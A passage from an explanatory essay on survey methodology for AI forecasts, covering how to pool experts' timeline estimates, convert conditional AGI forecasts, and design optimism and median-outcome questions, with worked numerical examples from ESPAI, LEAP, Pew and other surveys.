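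Adamczewski uses pairs of forecasts to show how the two kinds of mean differ. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the mean of the probabilities is 5.5%. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 30, or 3.2%. If the lower forecast is 0.1% instead of 1%, the mean of the probabilities falls only slightly, to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds drops to the equivalent of 1.0%.

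Whether that sensitivity is useful depends on why someone answered 0.1%. A forecaster who knows of a specific obstacle may have good reason to be ten times less confident than a colleague, and the mean discards most of that information. But a respondent may also write 0.1% to mean "no", and then a careless answer dominates the result. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean, starting with the example of someone new to a subject who has heard 1% from one expert and 10% from another and can't tell whom to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the newcomer should weight the two estimates equally and answer 5.5%.

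The geometric mean of odds has a different theoretical advantage. If new evidence triples both forecasters' odds, the geometric mean of their odds also triples, so an analyst gets the same answer by pooling before or after they update. The arithmetic mean gives 14.9% if the analyst pools first and 14.0% if the forecasters update first. The geometric mean of odds has also tended to score somewhat better than the arithmetic mean on resolved questions about geopolitics and other topics.

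This method fails on ESPAI's data, however, because so many answers are 0% or 100%. A probability of 0% means odds of zero, and multiplying by zero gives zero whatever the other answers are, so Olga alone determines the pooled figure for 2032 in the table. A single 100% has infinite odds and forces the result to 100%. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the result is undefined. The same problems arise with respondents who never gave either answer, because their fitted curves come so close to 0% or 100% in most years that a computer rounds them to those values.

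An analyst can prevent this by *winsorising*, which means replacing extreme answers with less extreme ones, for example by raising everything below 1% to 1%. But the choice of limits greatly affects the result. In Adamczewski's trials, the limits had to be roughly 10% and 90% before the geometric mean of odds resembled the ordinary mean for HLMI and FAOL. He considers these limits far too severe, because one form of the survey asks people when the probability will reach 10% and 90%, and it would be odd to distrust those probabilities.

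That leaves the mean and the median. One advantage of the median is that it gives the same curve whether it is applied vertically (to the probabilities for each year) or horizontally (to the years for each probability). If more than half of a group gives at least a 50% chance by 2045, then more than half has a median date of 2045 or earlier, and vice versa. The same reasoning works for any other year and probability. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but hadn't found a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) had already shown that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions.

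Medians are common in other AI surveys too. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) fitted gamma curves by least squares, as ESPAI does, but pooled them with a median. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports on a 2025 survey that took the median of the forecasters' own medians, which was 2030 for machines that beat people at every cognitive task. Taking the median of medians requires no curves and gives the same middle date as pooling whole curves with the median, but it discards the early and late dates that show how unsure people are.

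The median also has a serious weakness when a group splits into camps. Suppose 51 of 100 people are certain that HLMI will arrive in 2040 and the other 49 are certain that it never will. The median curve jumps from 0% to 100% in 2040, as if the group had no doubts. The mean rises to 51% and stays there, which better describes what an outsider could conclude from their answers. Adamczewski found a similar split in the FAOL answers, which for 2080 and 2100 formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%.

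The mean has the opposite fault because it doesn't show whether a wide pooled curve comes from individual doubt or from disagreement. LEAP's analysts, who pool with a weighted mean of the curves, split the variance, a measure of spread, into a part for each. Say one panellist expects an event in about 10 years and another in about 30, each with a standard deviation of 5 years, and the two are weighted equally. The variance within each forecast is 25 and the variance between their central dates is 100, so disagreement accounts for four-fifths of the pooled variance of 125. Publishing this split would help readers of any pooled forecast.

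### Where the date of 2073 comes from

Unlike the published analysis, Adamczewski's preferred analysis of the 2023 answers merges the HLMI and FAOL answers, pools with the median, and uses curves that match all three of each person's points. The table compares his result with that of the earlier method, which he re-ran on the same data.

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
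|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, earlier method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, earlier method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His re-run puts the FAOL date at 2110, close to the published 2116.

Merging the two milestones moves the middle date to 2073. When Adamczewski kept them apart but used medians and his own curves, the 50% dates were very similar to the published ones. To merge them, he pooled both sets of answers. Because 1,714 people had answered about HLMI and only 774 about FAOL, he resampled the FAOL answers until the two sets had equal weight. The 2073 date is thus a compromise between two wordings, and there is no particular reason to weight them equally. If ESPAI had asked a third group about "all jobs" or "all economically useful work", the merged date would probably have been different.

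Using the median instead of the mean mainly changes the ends of the curve. For every milestone he plotted, the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it, so the median curve is steeper. This helps explain why his 20% and 80% dates are only 55 years apart, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone and almost 800 for FAOL alone. The FAOL date of 2843 shows how sceptics can hold down the mean. If a fifth of respondents give almost no chance even in the distant future, the mean cannot reach 80% until some of their curves begin to rise.

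Adamczewski rates his confidence in his own changes. It is high for flexible curves, which make almost no difference, and moderate for merging the milestones. It is "very low" for using the median, which has a large numerical effect, and he says he chose the median only because it gives the same answer in both directions. Someone who quotes 2073 as a correction of 2047 is therefore claiming more than he does. The steepness of his curve calls for particular caution because it depends on using the median, the choice he trusts least.

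He is very confident only about a change in presentation, which is to show how much respondents disagree. The middle half of respondents gave chances from 25% to 100% that full automation would be feasible by 2103. Grace and colleagues' graphs show a few dozen individual curves and a narrow band around the pooled curve. That band is a 95% confidence interval for the mean, so it shows how much the mean might have changed with a different sample of researchers. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people took part, and Grace and colleagues point out that respondents' predictions had not converged. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

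Part of the spread in the merged answers comes from how the question was asked, not from disagreement between people. Half the respondents saw a form of the question that produces later dates, and the wording of the milestone added further differences. Adamczewski acknowledges that purists might call expert opinion unstable instead of divided. A survey designer can show this effect by publishing the spread for each form and wording next to the pooled result.

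For a short summary, he recommends giving two points on the curve instead of a single year. In his version, surveyed experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. In his shortest version, experts think it will most likely become feasible between those dates. This is a little too short, because it omits the 40% chance, on his pooled curve, that it happens earlier or later. A report with room for a full table should also include the median raw answers, which don't depend on a curve or pooling method, and release the anonymous data so that others can try different choices.

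### Converting a conditional forecast

Some surveys split a date question in two, asking first whether something will happen and then when, assuming it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports such a question from LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. Panellists gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave dates, assuming this happens.

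The median expert put the chance at 80%. On the assumption that it happens, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. A headline that said "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying each conditional chance by 80% puts it back in:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
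|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median date is the year when the right-hand column reaches 50%. That requires a conditional chance of 50% ÷ 80%, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. A straight line between those figures puts that date in 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance overall, with a conditional median date of 2047, so their unconditional chance by 2047 is 40%.

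The conversion matters more when the overall chance is lower. If the overall chance were 60%, the conditional chance would have to reach 83% before the unconditional chance reached 50%. Given the experts' conditional dates, that would happen only after 2065. If the overall chance were below 50%, there would be no unconditional median date this century, however early the conditional one was.

These spring figures also describe opinion at one moment, and some forecasts have since moved a long way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that by November 2026 they all expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Before that update, the highest chance any of them had given of its arriving before 2029 was 50%. However, their milestone differs from LEAP's, and they are a small group with early forecasts.

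Multiplying the published medians can also mislead, because the median respondent to the first question may not be the median respondent to the second. For example, one panellist might give AGI a 95% chance this century and, if it comes, a 30% chance that it comes by 2050. A second might give 80% and 70%, and a third 40% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, a pair of answers that no panellist gave, and multiplying them gives 40%. Multiplying each panellist's own two answers instead gives unconditional chances by 2050 of 28.5%, 56% and 20%, with a median of 28.5%.

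The 40% by 2050 and the date in the late 2050s are therefore approximations, and the published medians aren't enough to work out how far off they are. An organiser who has both answers from every panellist can avoid the problem by multiplying each person's two answers before pooling the results.

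## Scales from optimism to pessimism

Someone who expects machines to outdo people at every task by 2047 may welcome or dread that prospect. Surveys therefore ask separately whether a future with AI will be good or bad, and most offer a short range of answers between the two. These answers can't be scored later, because no statistic can be used to decide whether AI's impact was "somewhat positive". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* contrasts its own forecasting questions, which come with rules for settling them, with a question from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center about AI's impact over 20 years, which has no measurable outcome. The best available test of an optimism scale is whether people with different expectations give different answers, and the simplest scales often fail it.

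### Picking one answer

In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 US adults what impact AI would have on society over the next 20 years. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 16% expected a very or somewhat positive impact and 40% a very or somewhat negative one. Another 31% chose "equally positive and negative", and 13% were not sure.

Every year since 2021, Pew has also asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both, among 3,488 adults. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that nearly all the change came between 2022 and 2023, when the concerned share rose from 38% to 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

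People can answer this question without predicting anything. That makes it easy to answer, but it also means the 52% are not all pessimists. A father may be more concerned than excited when his daughter first drives alone and still expect her to come home safely.

### What a tick in the middle can mean

On a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, people with very different expectations can give the same answer. Someone who thinks AI will matter about as much as 3D television might choose the middle, and so might someone who sees a 50% chance that it ends most disease and a 50% chance that it kills most people. A government that prepared for the future the first person expects would be poorly prepared for either of the outcomes the second considers possible.

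The wording of the middle answer affects whom it suits. ESPAI's "more or less neutral" fits the postman. Pew's "equally positive and negative" fits the virologist a little better, but it best fits a teacher who is sure AI will both help her pupils with their essays and stop them learning to write. The postman has no good answer to Pew's question, because it doesn't offer "little impact".

Some surveys offer separate "no effect" and "don't know" options. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked elected officials in American counties, towns and townships how AI would affect the US economy between 2025 and 2050. Of the responses, 38% were growth, 24% decline, 16% "no effect" and 22% "don't know". The last two groups would have been hard to tell apart on a scale with only an unlabelled midpoint between growth and decline. In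 their review of earlier polls, Hatz and colleagues also note that a substantial share of people choose "equally excited and concerned" when it is offered. They interpret this as ambivalence or a balanced view, but the response doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Rating hopes and worries separately

A single scale treats hope and worry as opposites. One remedy is to have people rate each separately, so that they can score high on both. Some evidence suggests that many would. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews that its chatbot, Claude, held with 80,508 users in December 2025. Other copies of Claude then sorted the transcripts by the benefits and harms people mentioned. Those who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic measured five such pairs of benefits and harms, including learning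 and lost thinking skills, and saved time and extra work. In all five, people who raised the benefit were more likely to raise the harm.

The interviewer asked about hopes first, and then about ways AI might develop that would go against them, which encourages people to give matching hopes and concerns. Anthropic replies that this would have had a similar effect on every pair, whereas the increase ranged from 1.6 times to 3 times. That answers only part of the objection, because the second question may have reminded people of some harms more readily than others.

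The two ratings also need the same format. In a separate survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, Anthropic (2026) found that 48% put curing diseases among their hopes for AI and 64% worried about job losses. Respondents could choose only three hopes from a list of 17, but any number of worries from a list of 20. The higher figure for job losses therefore doesn't show that this fear is more common than hope for cures, and Anthropic warns that the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

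Ratings of worry also combine how likely a scenario seems with how bad it would be. In ESPAI's 2023 round, researchers rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% thought the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues point out that their results can't show whether a scenario rated highly because it was especially disastrous, especially likely, or both. A researcher who is certain of a moderate nuisance may give the same rating as one who sees a small chance of catastrophe.

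### Adding several statements into an index

An index combines answers to several questions into one number, so the wording of any one question has less effect. The Axios-CivicScience AI Sentiment Index, a monthly poll by a news outlet and a research company, began in October 2026 with more than 7,300 US adults. It covers AI's effects on quality of life, society, jobs and economic growth, and support for AI development and new data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). The first result was 41.8 out of 100.

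That number alone doesn't show how much answers varied by topic. Positive answers exceeded negative ones by 10 percentage points for economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points for job creation. Negative answers also outnumbered positive ones on the other four measures, for which the article gives no figures. If 50 on the index represents an even balance and the six measures count equally, the average balance was −16.4 points across all six and about −19.5 across those four.

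The index also mixes forecasts with preferences. A woman who expects AI to cure her mother's illness but doesn't want a data centre near her home lowers the score, even though she is optimistic about the future. If a dispute over electricity prices turned people against data centres, the index would fall even if nobody had changed their mind about what AI will do. The six separate results are more useful than their total, so a designer who publishes an index should always print them beside it.

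### Spreading 100% over the outcomes

ESPAI's outcome-allocation question, in which Ruth divided 100% among five long-run results for humanity, distinguishes the postman from the virologist. The survey's example of the best result is rapid growth in human flourishing, and its example of the worst is human extinction. The postman would put nearly everything on the neutral result, while the virologist would put 50% on each extreme.

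In 2023, 68% of researchers gave good outcomes a higher total probability than bad ones. Grace and colleagues call these people *net optimists*, and those who gave bad outcomes the higher probability *net pessimists*. They also cite a Generation Lab poll from that year, which found a similar share using an ordinary scale, with 72% of 216 computer science professors somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". From the professors' answers alone, a reader might picture a cheerful majority and a worried minority.

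In ESPAI, 48% of net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Of all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremes. Net optimists were 68% of the sample, so those who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance made up about 33% of all respondents (0.68 × 48%). Since 58% of all respondents gave it at least that chance, more than half of those who did were net optimists.

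An analyst can still get a single number for each person by scoring the outcomes from +2 to −2 and averaging the scores, weighted by the person's probabilities. Grace and colleagues use a weighted sum like this to order respondents from most to least optimistic in a graph. The table shows this average for the answers that Ruth, Karim and Olga gave at the start. The spread is the standard deviation of each person's forecast, in steps of the scale. In the last column, an extremely bad outcome scores −10 instead of −2.

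| | Score | Spread | Score with −10 for extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Karim | 0.4 | 1.7 | −2.0 |
| Olga | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.5 |

On a five-step scale, all three would round to the middle, although Karim's spread is almost twice Ruth's. He is also the most optimistic of the three by the first scoring and by far the most pessimistic by the last. Using equal steps means treating human extinction as only twice as bad as a future that is bad on balance, which few people would accept if asked. Every set of weights involves such judgements. For groups, it is safer to report the share of net optimists and the share who give at least 5% to each extreme, because neither needs weights. Another approach is to find the middle of each person's range of outcomes.

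### Four meanings of "optimistic"

ESPAI asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them feel most optimistic for humanity's future. Of the respondents, 35% chose slower progress than at present, 27% the current speed, and 39% faster progress. About a third of these researchers would therefore have reason to be less hopeful if they learned that AI was arriving sooner than expected, even though writers on AI often call someone an optimist for expecting rapid progress.

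Forecasts of specific outcomes also show that experts don't necessarily expect faster AI progress to make life better in every way. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, LEAP's experts forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. But as the report's title indicates, they did not expect happiness to rise along with health and wealth. Similarly, in Pew Research Center's earlier *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 74% of AI experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive over the next 20 years, but only 22% thought it likely to make them happier.

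"Optimistic" may also mean that someone expects AI to be important. LEAP measures this with the *Technological Richter Scale*, which the American statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (technologies of the decade), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). Respondents divide their probability among the levels that AI might reach by 2040. In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave an average of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10.

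Like an earthquake's magnitude, the level measures the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad. The virologist could therefore put all her probability on level 10, since both of her futures belong there. LEAP's results confirm that size and goodness are separate. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average expected level in 2026 was 8.06 for experts, 7.89 for superforecasters and 7.25 for the public. Yet in the 2026 survey, superforecasters were the group that most often expected AI's impact to be positive. The rise in experts' average expected level from 7.86 in 2025 to 8.06 in 2026 therefore shows that they had come to expect a bigger change, but not that they had become more optimistic.

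Psychologists use *dispositional optimism* to mean a general tendency to expect that things will go well. They usually measure it with the Life Orientation Test, which Michael Scheier and Charles Carver published in 1985. Its statements concern the respondent's general outlook rather than a particular subject. The 1994 revision scores agreement with three optimistic and three pessimistic statements in opposite directions, so somebody who agrees with everything gets a score in the middle. A survey that includes the test can check how far answers about AI reflect general optimism. If most of the net optimists were optimistic about everything, their answers would be weaker evidence about AI in particular.

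Cantril's ladder, which the social psychologist Hadley Cantril introduced in the 1960s, measures how good a life a person expects. Respondents picture a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst, and mark where they stand now and where they think they will stand in five years. The difference shows whether they expect their lives to improve. The ladder shouldn't replace a question about AI, because a student who expects to climb three steps may be thinking of graduation and a first salary. It is most useful when compared with a question about the world's future, because someone who expects a better life but a worse world has not simply answered every question pessimistically.

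Readers usually want an optimism scale to measure whether respondents expect good or bad results for the world, and only a question about those results does this. If a questionnaire uses the word "optimistic", respondents have to decide for themselves which of its meanings to use.

### Whose future, and how far off

Even a question that is clearly about good and bad results has to specify for whom. The table shows the answers to three versions of Pew's 20-year question. The balance is the positive share minus the negative share.

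| Impact of AI over 20 years on | Respondents | Positive | Equally both | Negative | Not sure | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society (2026) | Public | 16% | 31% | 40% | 13% | −24 |
| Them, personally (2026) | Public | 23% | 27% | 31% | 19% | −8 |
| The United States (2025 report) | Public | 17% | 33% | 35% | 16% | −18 |
| The United States (2025 report) | AI experts | 56% | 23% | 15% | 6% | +41 |

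The same people in the same survey were considerably more pessimistic about society than about themselves. Society consists of people like them, so if AI harms society on balance, many of those who expect to be unharmed will be wrong, unless the harm falls heavily on a few people or on things that people don't count as personal, such as elections. A survey that asks only about society will make the public look more pessimistic than one that asks only about the respondent, even though both results are valid.

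Some surveys seem to show more optimism about the country than about respondents' own communities because they ask about a different subject at each level. The local officials expected AI to reduce jobs in their own communities (48%, against 17% who expected more jobs) but leaned towards expecting growth in the national economy (38% against 24%). The balances, −31 for jobs and +14 for the economy, are close to the −30.4 and +10 in the Axios-CivicScience poll, whose statements didn't distinguish between local and national effects. Berkowitz describes the gap in that poll as one between AI's collective and individual effects, though new jobs and economic growth are both collective. In both surveys, the more likely explanation is that people expect AI to produce more with fewer workers, whether locally or nationally.

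The topic of a question can affect the answers more than anything else in it. In Pew's 2025 report, 84% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over 20 years, and 11% expected a positive effect on elections. Among the public, the figures were 44% and 9%. LEAP's spring 2026 survey asked about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, and 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected it to be somewhat or very positive. Of the experts, 72.7% expected people to get better at problem-solving, but 68.4% thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. At least a quarter of the experts must have expected both a positive overall impact and worse relationships. To answer the overall question, each expert had to decide for themselves how to weigh relationships against problem-solving.

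Evidence on the time horizon is weaker. Hatz and colleagues asked officials about AI's overall effects up to 2100, the most distant date in these surveys. In 2022, 37% expected positive effects and 35% negative ones. In 2023, the figures were 22% and 55%. Little can have happened in that year to justify such a large change in expectations for the 2090s, though the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 certainly changed what officials had heard about AI. Answers to Pew's question about concern over AI in daily life moved in the same direction that year. This suggests that some people base their answers about 2100 on their feelings about the present.

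Researchers' answers didn't follow that pattern. Between ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 rounds, the median probability stayed at 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, while the mean for extremely bad fell from 14% to 9%. Researchers already knew about language models, and they had to divide up 100% instead of picking a word. Either difference might explain why their answers stayed steady. Measuring the effect of the horizon would require asking random groups the same question with only the date changed, for example to 2035, 2050 or 2100.

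### Labels, scale points, "don't know" and question order

The clearest experiments on these details come from surveys on other subjects. In a 1991 study, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how successful they had been in life, on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points were numbered from 0 to 10, 34% chose one of the lowest six, compared with 13% when they were numbered from −5 to 5. Respondents apparently took 0 at the bottom to mean no success and −5 to mean failure. There would probably be a similar effect if one AI survey numbered its answers from 1 to 7 and another from −3 to 3. It is safer to label every answer in words and leave out the numbers.

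Examples inside a label may also influence answers. "Extremely bad" would cover permanent dictatorship, but ESPAI's label mentions only human extinction, and the answers to it were close to those for separate questions about extinction and similar disasters. Grace and colleagues once tested adding an example about biased systems to their definition of AI safety research for half the respondents, and it made no difference. They haven't reported a similar test of the outcome labels, where the example is much more vivid.

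Reliability studies generally support using five to seven points, but adding points doesn't make an ambiguous middle clearer. The postman and the virologist would both choose the middle point whether the scale had seven points or twenty-one. How the analyst classifies the middle matters more. Anthropic rated its interviews from 1 to 7 for sentiment towards AI and counted 5 or above as positive, which gave 67% worldwide. Its regional comparison gives an average of 33% for negative sentiment. Since these add up to 100%, the interviews rated 4, the midpoint, must have been counted as negative. In its survey of Americans, the company counted anyone at or above "somewhat worried", the second-lowest of five levels, as worried. This gave 64% for job losses, and counting only the top two or three levels would have given a smaller number.

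Middle answers and "don't know" draw people away from both sides. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported experiments in which an explicit middle answer typically attracted 10 to 20% more respondents than an unlisted one, usually without much change in the balance between the sides. In the results above, 42.0% of LEAP's public panel expected a positive impact on the country, compared with 17% of the public in Pew's report, where "equally positive and negative" and "not sure" together took 49%. If those people had been forced to choose and had divided like everyone else, Pew's positive share would have risen to 17 ÷ (17 + 35), or 33%, still well short of 42%. The answer options alone are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, and much of it probably comes from who was in each sample.

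Of all the experts Pew surveyed, 56% were positive. The same calculation raises this to 79% by counting only those who took a side. Both figures are accurate. Reports should give the full set of answers, including "not sure", so that readers can see which figure they are getting.

Surveys of the public should keep a "don't know" option. Between 20% and 26% of the local officials chose it for questions on inequality, bias, the national economy, international conflict and great-power war, and 28% of the public in Pew's 2025 report were unsure about AI and criminal justice. Without that option, many of these people would have chosen the middle of the scale, as many respondents already do. Simple wording can reduce the number who answer "don't know" because they don't understand the question, rather than because they have no opinion. A Pew researcher told 80,000 Hours that the organisation avoids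 jargon and keeps its AI questions "at a broad attitudinal level". The drawback is that one respondent may be thinking of a chatbot and another of a robot surgeon.

Earlier questions can change how people interpret later ones. In 1988 Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz asked American students how happy they were with life and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost unrelated when the question about life came first (a correlation of −0.12) and strongly related when it came second (0.66). Later studies mostly found smaller effects. If an overall question about AI follows a page about job losses, people may treat it partly as a question about jobs. The overall question should therefore come before any list of particular benefits and harms.

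### A model pair of items

The following two items are for a survey of the public or of experts in 2027.

> Compared with how things would have been if AI had stopped improving in 2027, will AI on balance have made things much better, somewhat better, neither better nor worse, somewhat worse or much worse for humanity as a whole in 2050? You can also answer "don't know". What is the chance that AI will have made things *much better* for humanity by 2050? What is the chance that it will have made them *much worse*? By "much better" we mean a gain as great as that from modern medicine, and by "much worse" a loss at least as great as that from a world war. Your two answers can add up to anything from 0% to 100%.

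Asking respondents to compare 2050 with a world where AI stopped improving keeps other influences, such as climate change, out of their answers. "Humanity as a whole" rules out answers about the respondent's own job or country. With the two examples, "much" means roughly the same amount to everyone, and the examples come from history so that no particular AI disaster dominates the scale. People who answer "don't know" on the scale should still see the question about chances, because someone with no idea whether things will get better or worse may be quite sure that they will change.

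Suppose 1,000 people take part and 300 choose "neither better nor worse". Of these, 170 give no more than 5% to either extreme, 60 give at least 30% to each, and 70 fall somewhere between. The organisers would report that 30% are neutral if they had only the scale, but with both items they can report that 17% expect little change and 6% see a large chance of both something wonderful and something terrible. They should choose the limits of 5% and 30% before seeing the data, since the shares depend on them.

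A random half of respondents should see the scale running from worse to better, and a random half should answer the question about chances first. If the sample can be larger, another random group can answer the items about their own lives instead of humanity, with the rest of the wording unchanged.

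## Asking for the median outcome for humanity

A *median-outcome question* is another way to reduce a person's range of futures to a single answer, instead of five percentages. Respondents order humanity's possible long-run futures from worst to best and name the one with half their probability on each side. The analyst doesn't have to decide how many times worse extinction is than a mildly disappointing century. The drawback is that someone who expects a pleasant future and someone who sees a one-in-three chance of catastrophe can give the same answer.

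### Agreeing on an order, a date and a meaning

A median-outcome question requires ranking possible futures from worst to best, and people disagree about where some of them belong. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports the views of 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They estimated the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose its power before 2100. One took the loss of power to mean a future that preserves few or none of our values. Another thought it quite likely but not necessarily bad. The first would rank that future near the bottom, while the second might put it in the middle. The organisers of a median-outcome question therefore have to write the ranking themselves and show it to everyone.

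The date a question asks about matters because risk accumulates over time. Suppose Ruth thinks humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year. She should then give it a 93% chance of surviving the next 75 years, but only a 37% chance of surviving the next 1,000. Her median outcome changes from survival to extinction after about 690 years, even though her estimate of the yearly risk stays the same. ESPAI's phrase "in the long run" leaves each respondent to choose a date.

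Respondents also have to know what a median is. It can be explained as "things are about as likely to turn out better than this as worse", but that is only approximate when there are a few broad outcomes. Strictly, an outcome is a median if the person gives at least a 50% chance to that outcome or better, and at least a 50% chance to that outcome or worse. If someone puts exactly 50% on each extreme, all five outcomes meet this definition, so any answer is correct.

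### Two forecasts with the same median

Two more imagined researchers, Tariq and Helen, each divide 100% among ESPAI's five outcomes. The *expected values* in the last two rows are probability-weighted scores from +2 to −2, calculated as they were for Ruth, Karim and Olga.

| | Tariq | Helen |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 45% | 10% |
| On balance good | 10% | 60% |
| More or less neutral | 5% | 20% |
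| On balance bad | 5% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 35% | 0% |
| Median outcome | On balance good | On balance good |
| Most likely outcome | Extremely good | On balance good |
| Expected value | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Expected value with −10 for extremely bad | −2.55 | 0.70 |

Tariq and Helen have the same median outcome, "on balance good", because that is where each person's running total, counted from the best outcome, passes 50%. Tariq's total rises from 45% to 55% there, and Helen's from 10% to 70%. Yet Tariq sees a 35% chance of catastrophe and Helen sees none. He is more optimistic than she is if we compare their most likely outcomes, or *modes*, but more pessimistic if we compare expected values. The size of the gap in expected value depends on the score given to catastrophe.

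The median is useful to someone offered an even bet on whether the future will be better or worse than some level, while the mode is useful to someone who can prepare for only one scenario and gains nothing if the outcome is merely close to it. The mode also depends on how the organisers divide up the outcomes. If they split "extremely good" into two categories and Tariq gave 23% to one and 22% to the other, his most likely outcome would become "extremely bad", but his median would not change.

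Decisions about precautions should be based on the expected value. In a typical year a house doesn't burn down, so "no fire" is both the median and the most likely outcome, yet its owner buys insurance. Suppose that strict rules on AI would move 10 points of Tariq's probability from extremely bad to neutral, but also move 10 from extremely good to on balance good. His forecast becomes 35, 20, 15, 5 and 25. The median and the mode don't change, so neither gives him a reason to support the rules. His expected value rises from 0.25 to 0.35, or from −2.55 to −1.65 if an extremely bad outcome counts as −10.

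### Why survival is nearly always the answer

The median outcome is the one at which the cumulative probability, counted up from the worst outcome, reaches 50%. If extinction is ranked worst and a respondent gives it less than 50%, their median outcome is a future in which humanity survives. A respondent who raises their estimate of extinction from 1% to 49% may still give the same answer, but one who goes from 49% to 51% must switch from survival to extinction. Researchers therefore learn no more about extinction risk from a median-outcome question than from asking whether extinction is more likely than not.

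The rule has one exception, for people who consider certain futures worse than extinction, such as endless misery under a dictatorship. If such a person gives 10% to those futures and 42% to extinction, their median outcome is extinction, even though they give it less than a 50% chance.

Asking for the median outcome would hide much of the risk that respondents see. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts reports, researchers gave a mean chance of 16.2% to AI causing extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. If a third of them had answered 50% or more, the mean would have been higher than that even if everyone else had answered zero. So at least two-thirds of the researchers would have to name a median outcome in which humanity survives and keeps its power. Most people who work on these dangers would have to do the same. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median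 answer of 25%, with the middle half of the answers between 14% and 50%. About three-quarters of this worried group were therefore at or below 50%, and a newspaper could truthfully report that most AI safety leaders have a median outcome in which humanity survives.

Answers would be unstable in a group whose estimates of the chance of extinction are close to 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event gave a median answer in the 40% to 60% range to a similar question beforehand. People near the middle of that range could switch their answer from survival to extinction if their estimate rose by a percentage point or two.

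### Beliefs with two peaks

Tariq gives his median outcome a 10% chance, so he is 90% sure that something else will happen. The median can be even less likely for other people. Someone who gives the five outcomes chances of 48%, 1%, 2%, 1% and 48% has a median of "more or less neutral", which they think has a 2% chance. This answer is as ambiguous as a tick in the middle of an optimism scale.

A small shift in probability can also move the median of a two-peaked belief a long way. If Tariq reads an alarming article and shifts 16 percentage points from extremely good to extremely bad, his median falls three steps, from on balance good to extremely bad. If Helen shifts 16 points from on balance good to extremely bad, her median doesn't change. A repeated survey could therefore show a sharp drop in optimism among people like Tariq and no change among people like Helen, even though both groups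 shifted the same amount of probability.

Some two-peaked answers may come from unfamiliarity with the format. *Practice Makes Perfect*, a study of American households that repeatedly forecast inflation, links experience of the survey to single-peaked distributions and more accurate forecasts. Most people who answer a question about humanity's future have had no such practice. But two peaks make sense for someone who expects people either to control very powerful machines or to fail to, with little in between. To distinguish the two cases, organisers can show respondents a chart of their answers and ask whether they meant to leave the dip in the middle.

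### What people give when asked for one number

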